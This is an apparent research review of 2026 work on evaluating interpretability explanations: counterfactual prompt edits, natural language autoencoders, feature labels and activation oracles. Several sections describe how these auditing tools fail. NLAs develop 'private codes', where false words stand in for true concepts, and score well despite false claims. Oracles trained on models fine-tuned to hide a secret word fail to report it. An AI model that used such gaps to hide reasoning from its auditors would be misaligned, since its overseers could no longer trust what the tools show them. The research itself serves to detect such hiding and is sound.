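In the CHIVE pipeline, the subject model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, claimed in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

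Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a free-form description of an activation, or an SAE with labelled features. Predictors could not run the edit themselves, because that would reveal the answer.

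These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help Opus 4.8 with a second subject, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tried different numbers of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts overnight, but saw no improvement. Without the transcript-only results for comparison, an AUC of 0.81 with an oracle would look like good evidence that the oracle works.

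The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. They contained softer clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Most of the information in these clues was already in the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by 0.001.

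The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and hurt it in others. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler optimising it. The transcript-only predictor attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation but never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, and the predictor switched to the correct answer. Opus presumably did not share Gemma's misconception, and the NLA helped to expose it.

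In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers. Opus accepted this reading and answered incorrectly, though it had answered correctly from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues don't attribute the mistake to shared training data, and one example is weak evidence, but it shows how a fact that all the models have learned can make a wrong explanation more convincing.

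Another experiment tested whether interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. It used four published cases in which researchers had found the cause of an odd behaviour with an NLA. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA paper appeared, received only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints, but I doubt that this explains the whole result.

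The null result has limits. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, argues that tools may be more useful where no clean prompt edit exists, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. The post also acknowledges that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with new models) have no transcript-only comparison, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.

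Claude chose which behaviours to investigate for the dataset based on what it found unexpected. It would have had no reason to flag a false belief it shared with the subject, so the dataset probably contains few of the faults that shared training data would hide.

### A rule that nobody could guess

One way to test whether an explainer is reading a model or guessing is to train the model on a rule that background knowledge wouldn't suggest. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow randomly generated decision trees. A model might see ten facts about a car, such as its brand, colour and price, and decide whether to buy it using a rule that depends on one to four of them. Because the rule is random, knowing which cars people like to buy doesn't help the explainer guess it.

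The explainer, GPT-5.1, saw ten of the subject's decisions and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to new cases, and the score was the share on which it matched the subject. Zhong and colleagues also controlled what the subjects revealed about themselves, by training some to state their true reasons, some to state false ones, and some to give no reasons. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two points:

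| Extra information for GPT-5.1 | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Subject's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the subject model worked best when its answers were truthful and did harm when they weren't. Gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, helped in all three conditions, as did relevance patching, a related method. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

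The likely reason is that many tools mostly showed which facts were in the input, which GPT-5.1 could already see. In a subset of the car models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word predictions, it accounted for 2%, while the fact's identity accounted for 47%. Showing which facts were in the input resembles text inversion in activation oracles.

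Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the observed decisions, V the subject's stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the subject's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the given information, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the decision beyond what the predictor already has. If it is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. The left-hand inequality holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool, though real predictors sometimes don't, as Gemini's results with the NLA show. What the explainer learned in training can be treated as part of D, so a tool can add less when the explainer could have guessed the answer anyway.

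Pando studies only small subject models, and the rules it plants in them by fine-tuning may be represented differently from behaviors learned in ordinary training. It also can't measure the harm from shared beliefs, because the rules are random, so GPT-5.1 has no prior belief about them and can't share a wrong one with the subject.

### When shared data hides a fault

Shared training data hides a fault when the explainer lacks the knowledge to recognise it and nothing in the evidence contradicts the wrong description. Common misconceptions are the clearest case, like the myths the explainer labelled "facts" in the earlier invented example. An explainer can predict the subject's behaviour well and still miss such a fault. If Opus had shared Gemma's belief about the compiler trick, it could still have predicted Gemma's behaviour, perhaps even more easily, but it would not have recognised the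 explanation as a mistake.

Shared conventions are harder to notice because they need not involve any false belief. One model that Karvonen and colleagues studied replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. Their investigator traced this to a strong habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, a habit that never appeared in the tests with R or JavaScript. It stood out because it overrode the user's data. If the user had supplied no data, a sine wave would have looked like a normal example, and an explainer with the same habit would have had no reason to mention it.

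When a topic is rare in both models' training data, the explainer may not be able to tell what the subject has made up. If both models have seen only three web pages about a village festival, for example, the subject may invent further details that the explainer can't distinguish from real ones. A second explainer could have seen the same three pages, so looking the festival up would be a better check.

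Shared data does little harm when the evidence settles the question. Anyone can check that a feature fires on words beginning with "w" by looking at the words, or that Gemma got the range of randomNum wrong by working through the arithmetic. Shared data also matters less when the fault comes from later training that the explainer did not share, as with Pando's planted rules. The censored topics show that this protection can fail if the explainer's own knowledge outweighs the evidence. Shared data can even help, since an explainer that has never seen decompiled code will struggle to label a feature that responds to it.

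None of the studies in this section varied how much training data the explainer and subject shared, so they don't show how many errors in explanations come from the overlap. Comparing explainers from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of shared data, because their architecture, size and later training differ too. A cleaner test would train a subject on extra documents that assert some false claims, and train one of two otherwise identical explainers on the same documents. It would then compare how often each explainer misses the subject's resulting errors. The planted claims would probably be less ingrained than real misconceptions, but any difference between the explainers could be attributed to the shared documents.

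## When the scorer shares the explainer's errors

A high score shows that a description contains information the scorer could use, but not that a person reading it would learn something true. The label "crocodiles" could score well on an alligator feature if the scorer and the explainer both confuse the two animals.

When the explainer and scorer are off-the-shelf models, errors they share must come from something they already have in common, such as training data. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the two models train together on each other's output, so the scorer can learn the explainer's mistakes as they appear. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much a high NLA score proves.

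### What a natural language autoencoder optimises

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two modified copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and nothing else, and outputs AR(z), its estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared error

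L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 is perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In each training step, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts with a small reconstruction error, while regression fits the reconstructor to the texts the verbalizer has just written. If the verbalizer habitually writes "mirror" when the subject is processing a story about a compass, the reconstructor will learn to turn "mirror" into the activation for a compass, and the mistake will no longer increase the reconstruction error.

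L doesn't require the verbalizer's statements to be true. Suppose someone swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything a finished NLA's verbalizer writes, then swapped them back before the reconstructor reads the text. The reconstructions and the FVE would stay the same, but a reader would see "dog" wherever the NLA used to write "cat". The same is true of any one-to-one swap, so minimising L can't select the true version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require z to be readable, or even related in meaning to h.

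The verbalizer's readable English comes from the warm start, a stage before reinforcement learning. Without it, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cutoff. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it learned in the warm start.

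Claude guessed from the snippet without seeing any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly web-like text instead of chats, but did not study carefully. Their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on Anthropic models throughout, so an error common to Claude models could pass through every stage. The verbalizer and reconstructor were modified copies of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start descriptions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the finished NLA's claims were true.

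Many of the claims are false in ways anyone can check. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the judge accepted 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

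### Starting from false descriptions

If Claude's guesses supply the vocabulary, wrong guesses could cause problems. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. They trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and their control NLA, with an ordinary warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

For a second NLA, they told Claude to identify the two or three features that mattered most for predicting the next words, then write related but completely false nonsense. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop's mandatory materials were silk, glue, scissors and plastic. But it correctly quoted the snippet's last word, "wheat", as it almost always did.

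The researchers then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and graded each one from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody fully knows what the activation represents.

| | Control FVE | False-start FVE | Control plausible claims | False-start plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 | 21% | 0.08% |
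| After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in score, but over 99% of the false-start NLA's claims were still implausible. The control's claims also became less plausible as its score improved. Opus 4.8 judged text in a style that another Claude model had taught. Judges tend to favour similar models, but this bias would probably have raised the plausibility figures.

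One reason the researchers suggest for the false-start NLA's high score is that the few true parts of each explanation may be enough for a good reconstruction. A typical explanation has three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely matters. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

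Alternatively, the false claims may help the reconstructor because they vary systematically with the text. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood about textiles and another about baking, the reconstructor can infer the topic from the falsehood. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers generated by another model also picks up that model's preference for a particular animal.

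If the reconstructor mostly ignores the false claims, the score gives an auditor no evidence about them either way, but if it relies on them, training will preserve them.

Training did remove some of what Claude had added. In another run, the researchers appended "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and the verbalizer learned to end its explanations with it. The sentence disappeared within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the reinforcement learning. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the content of the descriptions, for example by comparing the structure of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

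The likely reason is that explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish activations. This is reassuring about biases that affect every explanation in the same way, but less so about biases that depend on the text. If Claude described every popular myth as a fact, the word "fact" would still help the reconstructor distinguish myths from recipes, so the reward would favour keeping it.

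These experiments used one small, fairly old subject model and a small dataset, and a larger NLA might depend less on its warm start. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims than the Qwen control, but its FVE was lower (0.61). The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but it is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

### Replacing the reconstructor

One way to find out whether a reconstructor relies on false claims is to change a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction score r̃ is a rescaled cosine similarity, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. For a claim c in an explanation z, the test computes

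Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c changed),

and the claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised this to 4.2%. The score was still 0.75 after paraphrasing but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text. This fits the idea that a few true parts account for most of the reconstruction, at least for an NLA with an ordinary warm start. The 2.1% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected topics known to be encoded in the activations only 28% of the time.

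The audit's results also depended on which language model edited the claims. One model made valid edits only 68.4% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Dingeto switched to another model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Another control gave the reconstructor the original input text instead of an explanation. The input scored only 0.27, even though it can't contain false claims about itself. An explanation whose details are mostly ungrounded can score much higher. Dingeto attributes part of this gap, but not most of it, to the reconstructor having specialised in the style of explanations.

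To test explanations against known facts, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from templates. Each story has a name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and would go on to paint. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing her name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor relied on the false words, including "paint", which described a part of the story that the subject model hadn't reached.

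Dingeto calls these false words "private codes". They appeared in all five runs with standard training. To test whether only the original reconstructor could read them, Dingeto replaced it with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's text. For the parts of the story where codes had formed, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The overall score also fell by 0.17 to 0.38, a drop that an auditor could notice without knowing which claims were false.

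The swap detects a kind of code that paraphrasing could miss, in which one concept stands for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated them into French, and found little loss of FVE. They concluded that there was little sign of hidden messages in the wording. But if the reconstructor has learned that mirrors stand for compasses, the French word for "mirror" may work just as well.

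Dingeto found a similar pattern in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text rather than the synthetic stories. Of the words the verbalizer stated, 48% were grounded but only 6% were true. But an independent reconstructor is harder to build for a model of real text, because someone has to supply the descriptions it learns from. If Claude wrote them for both reconstructors, both could learn Claude's errors.

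An external judge of truth helps less if the verbalizer rarely writes a true explanation. Using one to choose the best of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Training the verbalizer to make grounded claims improved the reward used in training but not the results of the independent audit.

The only repair that held up was to retrain the subject model so that a simple classifier could read certain facts from its activations. In the synthetic stories, the codes disappeared and the verbalizer described the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from about 6% to between 44% and 46%, but the gap between grounded and true words narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points. The repair also applies only to facts chosen in advance.

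Dingeto also measured how easily someone could insert a false claim without lowering the score much on the repaired Pythia model. Replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173, but the false word that did the least damage lowered it by only 0.022. An explainer optimized to score well would therefore lose few points by making a well-chosen false claim.

### An independent reader

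A reconstructor, even an independent one, has to learn how to turn text into activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead gave the explanations to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model with no such training, and had it answer questions about the source text from the explanation alone. Since general knowledge of the topic might be enough to answer, they paired similar texts with opposite answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" For each question, the model saw either the matching explanation or the explanation of the other text. The difference between the log-probabilities it gave to the correct answer in the two cases measures how much specific information the explanations contain.

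For NLAs on three open models, this measure rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates. The reader had no part in the training, so the explanations became more informative, not just easier for their own reconstructor to decode.

Most of the rise came from the mismatched explanations. Without an explanation, the reader was at chance and gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5. Converting Lek and colleagues' averages to probabilities gives 0.60–0.67 with a matching explanation after the warm start and 0.68–0.82 later in training. With a mismatched explanation, the probability was 0.22–0.32 after the warm start and 0.08–0.20 later. A mismatched explanation should mislead the reader, because it describes a text for which the opposite answer is correct. The logarithm also exaggerates its effect, since a probability of 0.5 can at most double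 but can shrink towards zero without limit.

Over the same period, the explanations became less accurate. A separate judge, also DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was given the source text and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76.3% and 92.6% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share, with 7.4% of its claims supported. Claude Opus 4.8 marked a similar share, 7.6%, as supported in the control NLA from the false-start experiments. The two NLAs and the grading instructions differ, but the similar results from two developers' judges are reassuring.

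An explanation can be both informative and wrong. In one example, the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could correctly infer that the passage is about someone's real name, but would get the name wrong. An independent reader can therefore confirm that an explanation carries information, but only a judge that also sees the source can find the false details.

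Lek and colleagues' combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE in all three models, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in their Claude NLAs. The difference may come from the subject models or from how the two teams counted claims.

Lek and colleagues also scored explanations with a frozen reconstructor. Explanations from 200 updates into training scored 0.466, compared with 0.332 for those from the warm start, so the later explanations were better even for a reconstructor that hadn't adapted to them. But over those 200 updates, the co-trained reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on the new explanations and by only 5.7 on the old ones, which suggests that it mostly learned the explainer's current way of writing.

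The standard score can also give no credit for true information. Lek and colleagues show that, when activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest possible expected error for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the mean of the activations that the verbalizer might describe with z. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text saying "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west cancel out, so the mean is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no text at all.

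Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards the verbalizer when the text helps to remove the noise. "East or west" now earns credit, because it helps to decide which direction the noisy copy came from. The table compares the share of questions about the source text that the reader answered correctly with the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

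| Subject model | NLA | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| | Retrained, standard score | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| | Retrained, standard score | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained, standard score | 77.5% | 81.3% |
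| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Readers could learn about as much from Flow-NLA's explanations, and fewer of the claims were false. But most claims still lacked support, because the new reward also favours whatever text helps predict the activation. Lek and colleagues add that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward, because they didn't run the models in the same way.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

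Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no reconstruction score can certify an explanation. Their example is an explanation with two claims, first that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. A high score therefore doesn't support the explanation's claim about the activation's purpose.

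Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening on the model. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced it with a feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer, however convincing the explanation was.

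The experiments support the core of the argument, but they also show that a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy than the argument implies. Šekrst and Geld assume that the part of an explanation that identifies the activation is usually accurate, but a description can identify an activation without being true. In Dingeto's stories, "mirror" identified the activation for a compass, and the false-start NLA scored 0.68 with almost no plausible claims.

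Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to claims about purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations of a prompt that rewarded Opus 4.6 for giving even numbers and edited them to describe a penalty instead. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations, which made the model give odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word simply points to a different region of activation space, and that this steering, not the score, showed what the activation does. They are right about the score, but the result shows that such words can affect the reconstruction, as they concede in the body of their paper.

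Steering is a better test when the explanation predicts a specific result. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents in the explanation of a half-written couplet, and the model switched to rhymes on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If "rabbit" had been a private code for something else, the edit would probably have produced a different word.

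Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from explanations and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one related to the text hurt it more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the whole pattern reflects how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, rather than whether it is true. True claims are usually the closest. The data fit this reading, and the trends were in any case too noisy to verify individual claims.

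None of these experiments tested the claims that most concern Šekrst and Geld. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, Dingeto checked specific facts, and Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation. It is therefore unknown whether an NLA's claims about a model's purposes are more or less reliable than its claims about the text.

Šekrst and Geld propose that users report claims about purpose separately from claims about content, and test a sample of the purpose claims by intervening on the model. They would also treat the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. This is cautious, but a claim isn't more likely to be false just because it is harder to check. They point out that independent evidence is scarcest for the behaviours auditors most want to find, such as hidden objectives, because the correct answer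 for a production model isn't known in advance.

### Causal tests and random networks for feature labels

Labels for neurons and SAE features have the same weakness, and the 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron explanations showed that even confident ones can fail a causal test. In a causal test, the subject model's behaviour determines the result, so a scorer that shares the explainer's misconception can't approve a label by itself. But a person or model still has to decide what the label predicts. If the label is "facts" and whoever chooses the test sentences believes the same myths as the explainer, the test may include those myths as examples of facts.

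Another control is to check whether the score would be just as high for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

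Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each review. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the activations still contain some information about the words that a classifier can use.

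SAE features can mislead in the same way. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Méloux and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers also produce apparently interpretable features. A label for such a feature could be correct if the feature responds to a particular word, but it would be a mistake to treat a good score as evidence that the network had learned a concept.

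Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to a network with the same architecture and random weights, and counting a finding only if it clearly exceeds what the random network gives. In their tests on classifiers, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call it a very low bar, and it doesn't deal with errors that the explainer and scorer share. A random network is unlikely to have a feature for popular myths, so if the explainer labels the trained network's myth feature "facts" and the scorer also mistakes the myths for facts, the label would easily clear the random baseline.

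## When the explainer is a copy of the model it explains

In most of the cases so far, the explainer and the subject were separate models that had learned some of the same things. Researchers usually build activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), however, by fine-tuning copies of the subject. A copy starts with everything the subject learned, including its false beliefs. If someone trained the subject to hide something, the copy may start out hiding it too. But the copy also starts with the same internal representations, so a direction that stands for legal terms in the subject probably does so in the copy. Starting as a copy could therefore make an explainer better at reading the subject, worse at reporting what it finds, or both.

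### How an activation oracle is made

To build an oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the subject and give it prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders, one for each activation taken from the subject. At layer 1 of the oracle, the software adds the subject's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

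h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers of the subject without separate calibration for each layer.

The copy then has to learn to use these inputs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million questions whose answers follow from the text that produced the activations. Some ask about instructions the subject received, such as what tone to take. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The largest group asks the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training leaves the copy's original weights unchanged and fits an adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the computation in each layer. For Qwen3-8B, this takes about 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

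Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original model, then applied them to versions fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave clues to a secret word without stating it, as in the party game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt.

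An auditor examining a suspicious model may not have a clean earlier version to train an oracle on. Even with one, the auditor might expect an oracle trained on the suspicious model's own activations to explain that model better.

### The secret-word experiment

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this expectation on Qwen3-8B. They made 20 subjects by fine-tuning copies of the model to play the same game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative subjects gave clues while avoiding the word, and strict subjects also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. Some subjects were trained only on the secret-word task, and others on an equal mixture of that task and ordinary chat.

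For each subject, they compared three kinds of oracle:

- The base oracle trained on activations from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, as in the recipe that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used.
- The own oracle trained on activations from a subject with the same secret word.
- The cross oracles trained on activations from subjects with other secret words.

They collected activations while the subject gave a hint, resisted an attempt to extract the word, gave a fixed reply such as "I understand", thought about the word silently, or answered an unrelated question. They then asked each oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" Claude Sonnet judged how close each answer was. For cooperative subjects trained only on the secret-word task, the results were:

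| | Base oracle | Cross oracles | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Exact word or a close associate | 99% | 86% | 51% |

The own oracle did worst, even though it should have been the specialist. Strict subjects were harder for every oracle, and the oracles differed less on them, but the own oracles still didn't reliably beat the cross oracles.

The damage was mostly specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva converted the oracle's activations near the end of the network into word predictions. The next table shows the correct word's median rank among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, where lower is better. The subjects were cooperative and giving hints.

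| Oracle trained on | book subject | flag subject | leaf subject | moon subject | wave subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| book | **97** | 1 | 171 | 2 | 7 |
| flag | 5 | **247** | 367 | 18 | 48 |
| leaf | 34 | 13 | **8,788** | 29 | 47 |
| moon | 4 | 3 | 68 | **267** | 15 |
| wave | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 | **252** |

In every column, the worst oracle is the one whose training activations came from a subject with that column's secret word. The pattern also held when Bersia and Gaintseva trained a single subject to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and measured the probability each oracle gave to each word. On hints, the moon oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.143, compared with 0.239 from the leaf oracle and 0.320 from the base oracle. The leaf oracle gave "leaf" 0.011, compared with 0.069 from the moon oracle and 0.060 from the base oracle.

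Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the own oracles still represent the word but fail to report it. They fitted linear probes to the oracles' activations to predict which of the five words the subject was hiding. On hints, the probe for the leaf oracle was right 93.0% of the time at layer 33, compared with 94.3% for the base oracle and 20% expected from guessing.

The probe result is weaker than it looks. The probes used the average activation over the oracle's answer, so they could pick up the words of the answer. If the leaf oracle always answered "tree" for the leaf subject and gave the right word for the other four, a probe could separate the five subjects almost perfectly without finding "leaf" anywhere. The probes were most accurate at layer 4, at about 98%. According to the paper's appendix, the subject's activations entered these oracles at layer 18, so at layer 4 the oracle had only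 the text of its prompt and answer.

Bersia and Gaintseva got better evidence by switching off the adapter of each model's own oracle six layers at a time and measuring the probability of the secret word on 20 hints. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23, the first six to process the injected activations, multiplied the probability by between 1.5 and 3.0, depending on the word. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. Switching it off in the oracle's first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, and switching it off in the last six made little difference. Training had apparently changed the middle layers in a way that kept the word out of the answer, though the rest of the oracle could still partly recover it. But they ran this test only on each oracle's own word, so some of the gain may be a general improvement not specific to that word.

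The failing oracles were also confident in their answers. On one set of hints from the leaf subject, the leaf oracle gave its most likely answer a probability of 0.86, slightly more than the base oracle's 0.80. But it gave "leaf" only 0.28, compared with the base oracle's 0.63. Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and keeping those that agree, but this would probably let many of these errors through.

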